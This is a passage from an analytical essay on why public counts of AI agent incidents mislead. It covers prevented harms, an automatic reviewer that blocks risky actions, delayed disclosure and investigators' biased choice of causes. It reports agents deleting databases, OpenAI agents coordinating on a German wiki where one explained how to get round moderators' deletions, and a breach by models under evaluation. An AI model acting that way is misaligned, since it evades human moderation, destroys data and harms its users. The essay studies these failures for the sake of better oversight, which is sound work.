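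More incidents don't necessarily mean each agent has become more dangerous. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most language-model applications in 2024 were chat interfaces or single-step tools, but that agents were the norm by 2026. If the number of agents grows tenfold and each causes half as many incidents, the total still rises fivefold. Invicti adds that this OWASP list treats models mainly as components of an application. OWASP has had a separate list for models that act on their own since December 2025.

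### Harms that never reach the record

Incident counts omit prevented harms. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents to manage their databases, and half of them limit the agents to read-only access. All the deletions will happen at the other 500. Every incident report will involve an agent with permission to delete, but the reports will omit the 500 companies where the limit worked and the jobs their agents couldn't finish because of it.

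Incident records also leave out most cases where the approval step stopped a harmful action. In the earlier example with six executable harmful actions, the automatic reviewer stopped about 5.3 and let 0.7 go ahead. Only those 0.7 could become incidents, so the public would see almost none of the reviewer's successes. Anthropic's log partly avoids this because it includes attempts as well as completed actions. Other companies could also record near misses, though they have little reason to publish them.

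Harms may take months to become public. Coker dates the Medicare breach to June 2026, while AsiaOne reports that Albanese gave the date as 18 July. The public heard about it in late September, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. Part of the delay may have occurred within the government, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. OWASP (2026) published its list on 3 August, seven weeks before the breach became public, so the list could not count it.

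Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used a German wiki to communicate. In June the moderators began removing the agents' pages, and one agent used a backup page to tell the others how to get round the deletions. The activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site. The outside researchers who studied the activity took this as evidence that the company had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose the episode.

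This kind of delay could make capability look less important than it is, because the harms that need the most skill may be the least likely to become public. A deleted database is obvious to its owner, who can post about it the same day, as Lemkin did. If an agent copies files from someone else's server, the owner may not notice. If the agent is a new model being tested inside an AI company, that company may be the only one that knows.

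The cause investigators name also depends on what they can change. Replit could separate its databases within days, but it could hardly have produced a model that never "panics", SaaStr's word for the agent's behaviour. When Anthropic introduced an automatic reviewer, it presented the deletion of its branches as the kind of action the reviewer would block. A company that hosts code might have responded to the same deletion by recommending stricter permissions on the server.

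The experts who commented on OWASP's list for ReversingLabs also tended to stress the factor closest to their own work. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, sees containing a fooled agent as a question of identity and authorisation. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of Liquibase, which makes software for managing database changes, asks what an agent may change and who verifies its work. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, opposes adding more gates and approval steps, and argues that agents need better feedback so that they can correct their own failures. Each may be right about some incidents, and people may also choose their employers because of what they already believe, but a tally of such diagnoses would partly reflect which experts were asked.

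It is sensible for a company that wants to prevent the next incident to choose the easiest fix, but counting those fixes doesn't measure what caused the harm. The Hugging Face breach probably needed skilled models, a route to the internet and a decision to let the evaluation continue. If ten incidents like it were all recorded under "permissions", the count would be ten for permissions and zero for capability and approval frequency, even though a change to either of those might have prevented all ten. Listing every necessary factor would be more accurate, but it would give thirty causes for ten incidents. Converting those into percentages would have the same problem as dividing a product into shares for each of its factors.

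Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded, along with a cause, which model the agent used, what it could execute, which actions needed a person's approval, and what that person saw. SaaStr's account includes some of these details, such as the shared database and the missing planning mode. To compare how often agents cause harm under different settings, researchers would also need the same details from deployments where nothing went wrong.
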